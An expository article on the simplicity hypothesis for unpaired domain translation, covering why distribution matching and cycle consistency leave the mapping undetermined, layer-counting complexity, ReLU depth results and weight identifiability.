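# The simplicity hypothesis in neural networks: does the smallest network that fits pick out one solution among many?

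## Why do unpaired examples leave the right mapping undetermined?

The simplicity hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how neural networks learn to translate one kind of data into another from unpaired examples. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple operations, with numerical weights that training adjusts. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) proposed that the shallowest network that fits the data, meaning the one with the fewest layers, tends to find the intended translation, even though many others fit equally well.

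Translation is a fairly ordinary learning problem when matched pairs exist. A network can learn to turn photographs of shoes into drawings of their edges from thousands of examples that pair a photograph with a drawing of the same shoe. Often nobody can get such pairs. No colour photograph exists of the view Monet painted at Argenteuil. Single-cell measurements destroy the cell, so biologists struggle to take two kinds of reading from the same one, as Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. The best-known method that works without pairs is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained on two unmatched sets of images at a time: horses and zebras, summer and winter views of Yosemite, Monet paintings and landscape photographs.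 Medical researchers have since used it to turn MR scans into CT scans, where a plausible image of the wrong anatomy would be worse than no image.

### The task and how networks learn it

*Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2021) uses shoes and edge drawings as its running example, and we follow its notation here. A domain is a space of examples together with a probability distribution over it. Domain $A$ is the space of shoe photographs with distribution $D_A$, and domain $B$ is the space of edge drawings with distribution $D_B$. The learner receives a random set of examples from each domain. The two sets are drawn independently, so a photograph in the first may have no matching drawing in the second.

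Behind the data stands an intended mapping $y$, which sends each photograph to the drawing of that same shoe. The learner never sees $y$. It has to choose a function $h$ from its hypothesis class, meaning the set of functions that its network architecture can compute, and the hope is that $h$ comes out close to $y$. The measure of closeness is the risk,

$$R[h,y] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,\|h(x)-y(x)\|^2 .$$

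The quantity that matters is the squared distance between the drawings the two functions produce from the same photograph, averaged over randomly chosen photographs. We can't calculate it from unpaired samples, because $y(x)$ is missing for every $x$.

What the learner can estimate is something weaker. Feed random photographs through $h$ and the outputs have a distribution of their own, written $h\circ D_A$. The setup assumes that $y\circ D_A = D_B$, i.e. that the intended mapping turns random photographs into random drawings of the right kind. So $h$ should do that too. To check whether it does, take a discriminator $d$, a function that assigns a number to a drawing, and compare its average on the outputs of $h$ with its average on real drawings. If $d$ measures the share of dark pixels, and the network's drawings average 10% dark where real ones average 4%, then $d$ has exposed a gap of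 0.06. The discrepancy is the largest gap that any discriminator in a chosen class $C$ can expose:

$$\mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A, D_B)=\sup_{d\in C}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[d(h(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D_B}[d(b)]\Big\}.$$

The class contains $-d$ whenever it contains $d$, so the sign of the gap does not matter. A discrepancy of zero means that no function in $C$ can detect a difference between the two distributions. A limited class of discriminators may miss differences that a richer one would detect. The 2017 paper used a slightly different formula, with a supremum over pairs of functions, for the same purpose.

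Nobody can search through all of $C$, so in practice the discriminator $d$ is a second neural network. Training alternates between adjusting $d$ for a few steps to widen the gap between its average score on the outputs of $h$ and its average score on real drawings, and adjusting $h$ for a few steps to narrow that gap. This is called adversarial training, and a system that learns this way is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. CycleGAN scores images a little differently from the formula above but trains in the same alternating way. The discriminator receives a drawing with no record of which photograph it came from, so this training never compares $h(x)$ with the correct drawing of $x$.

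### Swaps that no discriminator can detect

Suppose domain $A$ contains only two photographs, a boot and a sandal, each with probability one half. The intended mapping $y$ sends the boot to the boot drawing and the sandal to the sandal drawing. A function that swaps the two drawings also outputs half boot drawings and half sandal drawings, so its discrepancy is zero for any class of discriminators, just as it is for $y$.

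The swap works only if the boot and the sandal are equally likely. If the boot appeared 60% of the time, the swapped function would produce sandal drawings 60% of the time, and a discriminator could detect the difference. But in a training set of $n$ images, each image has the same probability, $1/n$. Benaim and Wolf (2017) observed in *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* that any shuffle of the target images therefore still gives a valid mapping. Ten images can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced CycleGAN that, with the adversarial loss alone, a large enough network can map its inputs to "any random permutation of images" in the other domain.

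The general version needs no finite sample. Let $P$ be a function that moves drawings around within domain $B$ but leaves their distribution as it was, so that $P\circ D_B = D_B$. Then

$$(P\circ y)\circ D_A = P\circ(y\circ D_A)=P\circ D_B=D_B .$$

The function $P\circ y$ first maps each input to the right drawing and then replaces that drawing with another, and it matches the target distribution exactly as well as $y$ does. Galanti and colleagues call such a $P$ a density-preserving map. In their formal definition, $P$ qualifies at level $\epsilon_0$ if the discrepancy between $P\circ D_B$ and $D_B$ is at most $\epsilon_0$. Later authors mostly speak of measure-preserving automorphisms, which must preserve the distribution exactly and usually must also be invertible.

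A one-dimensional case shows how bad the result can be. Imagine that a single number $b$ describes each drawing, and that $b$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The reflection $P(b)=2\mu-b$ preserves the curve, an example that Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, use to explain the problem. The risk of the reflected mapping is

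$$R[P\circ y,\,y]=\mathbb{E}\,(2\mu-2b)^2=4\sigma^2 .$$

A function that ignores its input and always outputs the average $\mu$ has a risk of only $\sigma^2$, a quarter of the reflection's. Any reasonably good discriminator would reject this constant function, but none can reject the reflection, so discrepancy and risk can rank two candidates in opposite orders.

Real data almost certainly have such maps too, even without the unusual symmetry of a bell curve. Shrestha and Fu proved that if a continuous density is positive everywhere on a simply connected region (roughly, one piece without holes), some continuous map other than the identity preserves it. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. If a smooth invertible function can generate the images from Gaussian noise, then rotating the noise before generating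 rearranges the images smoothly without changing their distribution. This assumption is not far-fetched, since good invertible generative models exist for natural images. However, these proofs show only that such maps exist, not how many of them a small network could compute.

### Why the round trip does not help

CycleGAN and its relatives add a second requirement. They train another network $h'$ in the opposite direction, from drawings to photographs, and penalise the pair unless going there and back returns the original. This is cycle consistency, which Galanti and colleagues call circularity. The full objective has four terms: the discrepancy in each direction, plus the round-trip error starting from each side,

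$$\mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)+\mathrm{disc}(h'\circ D_B,D_A)+R_{D_A}[h'\circ h,\mathrm{Id}]+R_{D_B}[h\circ h',\mathrm{Id}],$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the function that returns its input and the subscript on $R$ marks the distribution that supplies the inputs.

It sounds like a strong demand. Now suppose that $y$ and $P$ are both invertible, and try the pair $h=P\circ y$ and $h'=y^{-1}\circ P^{-1}$. The first term is zero by the calculation above. For the second, $P^{-1}$ also preserves $D_B$, since undoing a rearrangement that changed nothing changes nothing, and so $h'\circ D_B=y^{-1}\circ D_B=D_A$. The round trips cancel:

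$$h'\circ h=y^{-1}\circ P^{-1}\circ P\circ y=\mathrm{Id},\qquad h\circ h'=P\circ y\circ y^{-1}\circ P^{-1}=\mathrm{Id}.$$

Galanti and colleagues show that all four terms are zero even with full access to both distributions, because the second network learns to undo the first one's mistake. The 2017 paper illustrates this with handbags and shoes. If every striped bag becomes a checkerboard shoe and every checkerboard bag becomes a striped shoe, both patterns still appear among the outputs, and the return mapping turns each checkerboard shoe back into the striped bag it came from.

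Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that any two exact zero-loss solutions are related by exactly one invertible density-preserving map. If $h$ has zero loss, then $P=h\circ y^{-1}$ preserves $D_B$, and $h=P\circ y$. Cycle consistency therefore rules out functions that map several inputs to one output, but it doesn't rule out any invertible function that matches the distribution.

A low round-trip error is also poor evidence that the visible content of the source and output images corresponds. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found that the trained network encodes information about the source image in its output as a faint high-frequency signal, nearly invisible to people, and that the return network uses this signal to reconstruct the original.

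### Two ways to fail

A learner in this setting can fail in two ways. Its outputs may not match the target distribution, typically because the network is too limited to produce convincing drawings or because training collapses and the network maps many different inputs to the same output. Or its outputs may match the distribution but have the wrong alignment, meaning that the learner pairs photographs with the wrong drawings.

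Cycle consistency helps with collapse. When Zhu and colleagues used only the adversarial loss to train a network to turn street photographs into maps labelling each region (road, tree, building), it produced the same map for every photograph. Adding the round-trip terms raised the overlap with the true labels from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network trained on matched pairs reached 0.32. Zhu and colleagues suspected that closing part of the remaining gap might require some labels, because their method sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building. The method also tended to turn Monet's daytime scenes into sunset photographs until they added a penalty for changing the colours of images already in the target domain.

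Experiments where the right answer is known give cleaner evidence of misalignment. In *Learning to Discover Cross-Domain Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Kim, Cha and colleagues split a set of rendered cars, seen from angles between −75° and 75°, into two domains and trained their system, DiscoGAN, to map one to the other. The output angle tracked the input angle closely, but in mirror image, so cars facing left came out facing right. This is the same reflection as in the bell-curve example, with a mean of zero. With faces, the output sometimes rotated in the same direction as the input and sometimes in the opposite direction. Moriakov and colleagues gave CycleGAN the same collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, on both sides. The obvious solution is to leave every image unchanged, but the network tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s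 into 2s.

Adversarial training is not the culprit. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, show the same misalignment in flow matching, a newer technique that has no discriminator and learns a velocity field to carry points gradually from one distribution to the other. In a two-dimensional test by Shrestha and colleagues, the translated points covered the target region well and still had an average error of 0.83. Supplying one true pair cut that to 0.17. (Their method also favours mappings in which each input coordinate affects few output coordinates, so the pair did not do all the work.)

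More unpaired data would not have had the same effect. Extra samples make the estimate of the discrepancy more accurate, and a large enough network can then push the true discrepancy down, which deals with the first failure. To see why the second survives, imagine two worlds. In one the intended mapping is $y$, in the other it is $P\circ y$. Both worlds produce photographs from $D_A$ and drawings from $D_B$, so the data look exactly alike, even in infinite supply, and a given learning procedure returns the same $h$ in both. That $h$ cannot be close to two different targets. For squared error,

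$$\max\big(R[h,y],\,R[h,P\circ y]\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\,R[y,\,P\circ y],$$

which for the reflected bell curve comes to $\sigma^2$, no better than always guessing the average.

Supervised learning, where each training photograph comes with its correct drawing, escapes this. The learner can compute the average error on its training set $S$,

$$R_S[h,y]=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\|h(x)-y(x)\|^2,$$

and $P\circ y$ gives itself away at the first training photograph whose drawing $P$ moves. The labels fix the answer on the training points. What remains open is how $h$ behaves between those points, and further labelled examples narrow that down. An extra unmatched photograph only adds to what the learner knows about $D_A$, and complete knowledge of $D_A$ and $D_B$ was already not enough. Yet on shoes and edges CycleGAN produced images close in quality to those of a network trained on pairs, so something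 other than the data must often be steering it towards $y$.

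## What does the simplicity hypothesis claim?

Galanti and colleagues think the size of a network determines which mapping training finds. They propose that the least complex of all the mappings whose outputs match the target distribution is close to the intended one. They also guess that people who build these systems end up with "goldilock" architectures, which have enough layers to reach a low discrepancy but too few to compute the more complicated, wrong mappings. Training such a network therefore finds the intended mapping.

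This bundles together a claim about the data, a claim about researchers and a claim about training, and each could fail without the others.

The claim about the data is that the pairing people have in mind, a shoe with its own outline, is about the simplest pairing that fits. Nothing in the set-up guarantees this. Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, an early version of the same work, defined a semantic mapping as the one with the lowest complexity among all its permuted versions. This makes the claim true by definition, but leaves open whether the simplest mapping is the one people want. The later version improves on this by calling the claim a hypothesis. Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, gave the name "Occam's razor property" to the assumption that even the smallest class of networks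 that fits contains a function close to $y$. In 2021 Galanti and colleagues conceded that this property does not necessarily hold in practice.

The evidence offered about researchers' habits is that DiscoGAN's builders used eight layers for some datasets and ten for others. This is compatible with careful tuning, but how they tuned matters. Benaim and colleagues complain that people have to choose the settings of such systems by looking at the results of several options. Someone who keeps the depth at which shoes are matched with their own outlines has used some of the pairing information that the learner was supposed to do without. The hypothesis can explain learning from unpaired data alone only if people can recognise the right depth without knowing the right answers.

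In their 2017 paper, Galanti and colleagues find the minimal architecture by starting with a shallow network and adding layers until the discrepancy falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold may require more layers, so which architecture is minimal depends on the threshold. They recommend a lenient one because they want the small network for its alignment, not its image quality.

The claim about training is that if a network can represent only a few kinds of mapping that fit the data, it will learn one of them. This seems the safest of the three claims, but if several very different mappings are equally simple, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect training to produce the intended one.

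### The predictions

The hypothesis leads to three predictions:

1. In a small enough network, the adversarial loss alone produces the right alignment between domains that "share common characteristics". The learner needs neither matched pairs nor the round trip.
2. The depth needs careful tuning. With too few layers the network can't reproduce the target distribution, and with too many it can represent other alignments and may learn one of those.
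3. Apart from the identity, very few functions of low complexity preserve the distribution of a domain.

The claim that the adversarial loss is enough contradicted the literature of the time, which presented training with that loss alone as a baseline that fails. The condition about common characteristics makes the prediction harder to refute than it looks, because nobody can measure those characteristics in advance. If the method fails on handbags and shoes, a defender can always say that the two have too little in common.

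The need to tune depth is more surprising. In supervised learning, an extra layer usually does little harm, and networks large enough to memorise random labels still work well on real ones. Galanti and colleagues believed they were the first to draw this distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning. The distinction makes sense because labels rule out a wrong alignment at any depth, and without them the limit on the network has to rule it out.

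The number of simple density-preserving functions matters because it limits how many wrong solutions can be simple. Suppose $y$ and a rival $h$ both fit perfectly and both need $k$ layers. Then $P=h\circ y^{-1}$ preserves the distribution of domain $B$. For the networks the theory covers, inverting a $k$-layer function takes $k$ layers, so $P$ needs at most $2k$. If the identity were the only density-preserving function with $2k$ layers or fewer, $h$ would have to equal $y$.

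### Older versions of the idea

Researchers had linked unsupervised learning to small models well before GANs. Galanti and Wolf cite Richard Zemel's 1994 thesis at the University of Toronto, which applied the minimum description length principle to unsupervised learning. That principle scores a model by the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A more complicated model therefore scores better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. The simplicity hypothesis also favors small models, but it measures size in layers instead of bits and treats every mapping below the discrepancy threshold as good enough.

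According to the 2017 paper, people forgot the lesson once deeper networks began to perform best throughout supervised learning. A footnote adds that the description-length literature dates from a time when people wanted small hypothesis classes for supervised learning too, so researchers then had no particular reason to separate the two cases.

A closer precursor is output distribution matching, which Ilya Sutskever and colleagues proposed in 2015. It trains a function so that the distribution of its outputs matches the distribution of real labels, without any record of which label belongs to which input. This is essentially the adversarial term from unpaired translation, and it has the same alignment problem. Galanti and colleagues credit that work with evidence that a network can learn a meaningful mapping from very few examples if it is small. They added a definition of "small" that applies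 to a single function.

### Counting layers

The definition covers functions of the form

$$f = W_{n+1}\circ\sigma\circ W_n\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ W_1 .$$

Each $W_i$ is an invertible $M\times M$ matrix, where $M$ is the number of coordinates in an example. The activation $\sigma$ is the Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant $a>0$ other than 1. The complexity $C(f)$ is the smallest $n$ for which such a formula exists. This is the number of hidden layers, the layers between input and output where $\sigma$ is applied, in the shallowest network of this type that computes $f$.

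An invertible linear map has complexity zero. A function and its inverse have the same complexity, because the inverse of a Leaky ReLU is a Leaky ReLU with signs and scales changed, $\sigma^{-1}(t)=-\sigma(-t/a)$, and these changes can be included in the matrices.

The obvious alternative to counting layers was to measure the size of the weights, since most methods that keep a network simple penalise large weights. Galanti and colleagues object that weight norms do not compare well across architectures. In networks that turned male faces into female ones, the sum of the absolute weights rose from about 6,400 at four layers to about 72,000 at twelve, and nothing distinguished the sums at six or eight layers, where the translations were best. To make the norms comparable, they also copied each of the five learned mappings into an 18-layer network. The sum then rose and fell with no clear pattern,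 and was lowest for the mapping that the twelve-layer network had learned. This is decent evidence that the total size of the weights does not identify the best-aligned mapping among the five. It doesn't show that the number of layers identifies that mapping for the reason the hypothesis gives, or settle whether small weights matter among networks of the same depth.

They reject the VC dimension for a different reason. It is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way, so it describes a class rather than an individual function. The same is true of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise.

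Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single objects. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Galanti and Wolf describe depth as a proxy for it, with layers in place of the basic operations of a Turing machine. The proxy is rather loose, because the $M^2$ real numbers in a matrix in the formula above add nothing to $C(f)$, whether they are all ones and zeros or arbitrary in every decimal place. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, $M$ is 12,288, so a single matrix has about 151 million entries. Leaving the image unchanged and applying a random invertible scrambling to all its pixels both have $C(f) = 0$, even though a short program generally can't do the scrambling.

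The measure also ignores much of what distinguishes real architectures. It doesn't account for skip connections, which carry information past some layers and let a deep network behave like a shallow one. This was one reason the experiments used DiscoGAN and not CycleGAN, whose usual design at the time included such connections. DiscoGAN doesn't fit the definition either. Its layers vary in size, and its decoder uses plain ReLU, which can't be inverted because it sets all negative numbers to zero. Its layers are also convolutional, so each output depends only on a small patch of the layer below. Mirroring an image from left to right, for example, needs no layers in the theory because it only permutes pixels, but a stack of small convolutions may need many layers to carry information from one edge to the other.

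The value of $C(f)$ depends on what counts as a single step. In Galanti and Wolf's early version, only the identity has complexity zero, and every other invertible linear map needs two layers. Later work by the same group loosened the definition further. Benaim and colleagues call a network minimal if no smaller class in a nested family contains a network that fits, where a smaller class might have just one fewer hidden unit. *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2018) uses depth as an example but does not commit to a particular measure. This makes the framework more general, but the hypothesis predicts less if the user can choose the measure.

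### Depth means little without a limit on width

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. The definition of $C(f)$ fixes the width at $M$. This restriction matters because a network with two hidden layers can exactly compute any function that any ReLU network computes, if the two layers can be as wide as needed. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved this in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026).

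The proof settled a question about how many layers a ReLU network needs to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers. One hidden layer can find the larger of two numbers, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, then finds the maximum of four numbers in two layers, eight in three, and $n$ in $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. Every function that a ReLU network computes is a sum and difference of such maxima, so a depth that is enough for the maximum is enough for every such function. Hertrich and three co-authors conjectured in 2021 that no network can compute the maximum in fewer layers than the tournament, and several groups proved special cases, for example when all the weights are whole numbers.

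The conjecture was wrong. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues found a way to take the maximum of five numbers in two layers, where the tournament needs three. In July 2026, a computer search in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the two-layer result to twelve numbers. In August, Wang and Basu (2026) still called it "completely open" in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* whether any constant number of layers would be enough for all $n$. The question was settled two months later, when two layers turned out to be enough for all $n$.

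The two-hidden-layer construction is very wide. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplified it and gave an exact formula for its size. For the maximum of ten numbers, it uses 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while the tournament uses four layers with at most 15 units each. Narrower constructions may exist, but Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that at any fixed depth of three or more the width has to grow faster than the number of inputs.

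The simplicity hypothesis can therefore use depth to rank functions only if something else limits the width. A Leaky ReLU is a combination of two ordinary ones, $\sigma(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, so every function with a finite $C(f)$, including every wrong alignment, has an exact representation as a ReLU network with two hidden layers if the width is unlimited. If a low but non-zero discrepancy is acceptable, one hidden layer is enough, as mathematicians have known since the late 1980s. The theorem does not remove the differences in $C(f)$ itself, because $C(f)$ keeps the width at $M$. With that limit, the hypothesis is about networks that are both shallow and narrow, and it does not explain why $M$ should be the right width.

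The story also shows how hard it is to find a minimal depth. Specialists spent about five years on the maximum function, and their main conjecture turned out to be false. Nobody is going to work out $C(y)$ for a mapping between faces. An experimenter finds only the smallest depth at which a particular training run got the discrepancy low enough. This may be more than the true minimum if training failed to find a solution that a shallower network could represent.

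### The line-segment example

Galanti and colleagues motivate the hypothesis with a toy problem. Domain $A$ is a line segment in the plane, the points $(x,0.5)$ with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1. Domain $B$ is the same segment shifted up to $(x,2)$. The intended mapping sends $(x,0.5)$ to $(x,2)$, but infinitely many other functions also map the uniform distribution on $A$ to the uniform distribution on $B$, for instance by cutting the segment into pieces and shuffling them.

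Now restrict the learner to a network with one layer of two Leaky ReLU units, $h(v)=\sigma(Wv+b)$. The second output has to equal 2 for every $x$:

$$\sigma\big(w_{21}x+\tfrac12 w_{22}+b_2\big)=2 .$$

This forces $w_{21}=0$ and $w_{22}=4-2b_2$. The first output has to be uniform between 0 and 1. It is never negative, so the Leaky ReLU leaves it unchanged, and it equals $w_{11}x+\tfrac12 w_{12}+b_1$. A straight line keeps a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1 only if its slope is $1$ or $-1$. With slope $1$ the constant part must be 0, so $w_{12}=-2b_1$. With slope $-1$ it must be 1, so $w_{12}=2-2b_1$. That leaves two families of weights,

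$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2b_1\\0&4-2b_2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2-2b_1\\0&4-2b_2\end{pmatrix},$$

and they compute only two functions on the segment, $x\mapsto x$ and $x\mapsto 1-x$. (The paper prints the upper right entry of the second matrix as $1-2b_1$. That would give $0.5-x$ before the activation, which is negative for half of the inputs, so it must be a slip. The conclusion stands.)

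The network in this example doesn't have to be small to remove the ambiguity. Every function with a finite $C(f)$ is continuous and invertible, since it is a chain of continuous, invertible steps. A continuous, invertible function from one interval onto another must either increase throughout or decrease throughout. If it increases and preserves the uniform distribution, the share of outputs below $f(x)$ equals the share of inputs below $x$, so $f(x)=x$. If it decreases, the same argument gives $f(x)=1-x$. A network of this type with a hundred layers therefore has exactly the same two solutions. Both have complexity zero, because with $b=0$ the matrices above compute them with no activation.

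Small size is also not enough to pick out one solution if the network can send different inputs to the same output. With the same two hidden units and an ordinary output layer that need not be invertible, the network can compute $1-|2x-1|$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This function also preserves the uniform distribution, so it is a third solution. A round-trip penalty would reject it because it sends pairs of inputs to the same output. In this one-dimensional problem, cycle consistency therefore accounts for most of the effect that the example attributes to small size.

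Depth might matter if we allow a small discrepancy. A continuous, invertible function on the plane could then swap the two halves of the segment, provided that it sends a thin slice of points from the middle around the outside. This detour presumably requires extra layers. The hypothesis relies on that kind of penalty, but the example doesn't test it. Domains with more dimensions would also be a better test, because continuity and invertibility leave far more than two options there.

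Benaim and colleagues give a second example, in which domain $A$ is the diagonal segment of points $(x,x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and domain $B$ is an L running from 0 to 1 along each axis. One layer of two ReLU units, without biases, can send $(x,x)$ to $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ or to the same pair in reverse order. No other map of this form fits. The activation is needed here because no linear map can bend the segment. But the L is still a bent line, so continuity and invertibility again leave only two directions in which to lay the segment along it.

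In both examples, more than one solution remains. Galanti and colleagues call both solutions "semantic" and compare $1-x$ to the cars that DiscoGAN turned to face the wrong way. They trace such mirror images to linear maps that preserve the distribution at some point inside the network. A neighbouring matrix can absorb such a map, so the mirrored function needs no more layers than the original, and preferring shallow networks doesn't rule out either one. If a learner was supposed to find $x$, returning $1-x$ is as bad a mistake as the reflected bell curve was.

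## How many equally shallow solutions are there?

The line segment had two equally shallow solutions. Galanti and colleagues' main theorem gives a general limit. If the shallowest mappings from domain $A$ to domain $B$ have $k$ layers, there are at most as many of them as there are density-preserving maps with up to $2k$ layers. If a domain has few such maps, then few wrong answers are as shallow as the right one. The theorem doesn't show that there are few such maps, and Galanti and colleagues relied on an informal argument and an experiment to support that claim.

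### The counting argument

The argument is the one that compared $y$ with a single rival, applied now to any two $k$-layer networks $g$ and $h$ that fit exactly. Apply $h$ and then undo $g$:

$$P=g^{-1}\circ h .$$

This map preserves $D_A$. If $g$ and $h$ map a boot to different drawings, this map may turn the boot into a sandal, but the proportions of boots and sandals across the domain stay the same.

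Inverting $g$ takes $k$ layers, the same number as $g$. No activation separates the last matrix of $h$ from the first matrix of $g^{-1}$, so the two multiply into one matrix. The composition $g^{-1}\circ h$ therefore has at most $2k$ activations. Some of these may cancel, and all of them do if $h=g$.

If we hold $g$ fixed and let $h$ run through all the minimal mappings, different choices of $h$ give different maps $P$, because $h = g\circ P$. So there can't be more minimal mappings than density-preserving maps with $2k$ layers or fewer. The same argument works on domain $B$ with $h\circ g^{-1}$, and the theorem uses whichever domain gives the smaller bound.

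The bound is only an upper bound. If $P$ is a density-preserving map with $2k$ layers, $g\circ P$ fits perfectly but may need as many as $3k$ layers, so a domain could have many density-preserving maps and still have a single shallowest mapping.

### Groups of similar functions

Real networks never fit exactly, and a tiny change to the weights gives another function that fits about as well, so a literal count of solutions would almost always be infinite. The usual remedy is to count groups of similar functions instead. The covering number is the smallest number of groups needed to include every function, where any two functions in the same group must be similar. For example, a one-metre ruler has infinitely many points, but ten groups cover it if points count as similar when they are no more than 10 centimetres apart.

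With approximate fits the theorem becomes, apart from a small technical allowance,

$$N\big(H_{\epsilon_0}(A,B),\,\epsilon_1\big)\le\min\Big\{N\big(\mathrm{DPM}_{2\epsilon_0}(A;2k),\,\epsilon_2\big),\;N\big(\mathrm{DPM}_{2\epsilon_0}(B;2k),\,\epsilon_2\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $H_{\epsilon_0}(A,B)$ is the set of minimal mappings with discrepancy at most $\epsilon_0$, $\mathrm{DPM}_{2\epsilon_0}(A;2k)$ is the set of $2k$-layer maps that preserve $D_A$ to within $2\epsilon_0$, and $N(\cdot,\epsilon)$ is the number of groups at similarity tolerance $\epsilon$. The maps need only preserve $D_A$ to within $2\epsilon_0$, rather than $\epsilon_0$, because the errors of $g$ and $h$ can add up. The theorem also requires $\epsilon_0<\epsilon_1/4$ and $\epsilon_2<\epsilon_1-4\epsilon_0$.

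Galanti and colleagues call two functions similar if they have the same depth and their activations have nearly the same distribution at each layer. This definition ignores which input maps to which output. On the line segment, $x$ and $1-x$ both produce a uniform distribution, so they count as one mapping in the theorem, as do the identity and the reflection of the bell curve. One group can therefore contain both the right answer and its mirror image, and proving that there is only one group would not prove that there is only one answer.

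A count that does track alignment is easy to set up. Call two functions similar if the average squared distance between their outputs is small. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(P_1(x))-g(P_2(x))\|^2\le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|P_1(x)-P_2(x)\|^2 ,$$

so density-preserving maps that lie close together lead to mappings that lie close together, and the counting argument goes through as before. This version is less comforting, because the number of groups on the right now grows with every real difference between density-preserving maps.

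### Does a function determine its weights?

The layer-by-layer comparison brings in another assumption. It makes sense only if a function determines what happens inside the network that computes it, and strictly speaking it never does. We can swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing the function. We can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. A function has identifiable weights if such changes account for every difference between its minimal networks. In symbols, if $W_1,\dots,W_{n+1}$ and $V_1,\dots,V_{n+1}$ are two minimal sets of weights for the same function, then

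$$V_1=\tau_1W_1,\qquad V_i=\tau_iW_i\tau_{i-1}^{-1},\qquad V_{n+1}=W_{n+1}\tau_n^{-1},$$

where each $\tau_i$ only reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. (This is a different matter from whether the data determine the function, which is what the simplicity hypothesis is about.)

Galanti and colleagues proved this property for Leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they assumed it holds for every function and said the question was unsolved.

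As stated, the assumption is false. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\big(\sigma(\sigma(x_1)),\,x_2\big),$$

which bends the first coordinate twice and leaves the second alone. One hidden layer can't compute it, because two units with invertible matrices would crease the plane along two different lines and $f$ has a crease along only one. Two layers can, if the second coordinate gets through both activations unharmed. There are two ways to arrange that: let the first activation shrink the negative values and the second shrink the positive ones, or the other way round. After either, all values have shrunk by the same factor $a$, and the last matrix can undo it. The weights are

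$$W_1=I,\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1/a\end{pmatrix}$$

for one way and

$$V_1=V_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad V_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1/a\end{pmatrix}$$

for the other. To get from $W_1$ to $V_1$, $\tau_1$ would have to multiply a coordinate by $-1$, which the definition doesn't allow.

This function is rather special because two bends have to cancel exactly. The theorem may still hold if almost all weights are identifiable. There is a precedent in deep networks with the smooth activation tanh, whose weights, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) recounts, are identifiable up to reordering and sign flips if they meet a few generic conditions.

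Rolnick and Kording (2020) described how to recover the weights of an ordinary ReLU network from the creases in its function. Each unit creates a crease where it switches on. Creases from the first layer are flat, and later ones bend where they cross an earlier one, so the pattern of bends reveals the order of the layers. The method works only if every crease is visible and the creases of any two units in neighbouring layers cross. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that if the layers never get wider from input to output, there is a whole region of weight space where the function determines the weights, at least among typical weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this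 to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, and removed the restriction to typical weights.

All of these theorems establish that good regions exist, but there are bad regions too. According to Grigsby and colleagues, every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer also has a region of positive volume where the weights have hidden symmetries, meaning that they can change in further ways without changing the function. To see how common these symmetries are, they drew 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways small changes to the weights alter the function. They conjecture that a network without hidden symmetries nearly always reaches the theoretical maximum for this count. With three hidden layers, 25% of networks of width 5 reached it, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. With five hidden layers, the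 shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. The effect of depth is large, though these networks were untrained and fairly small.

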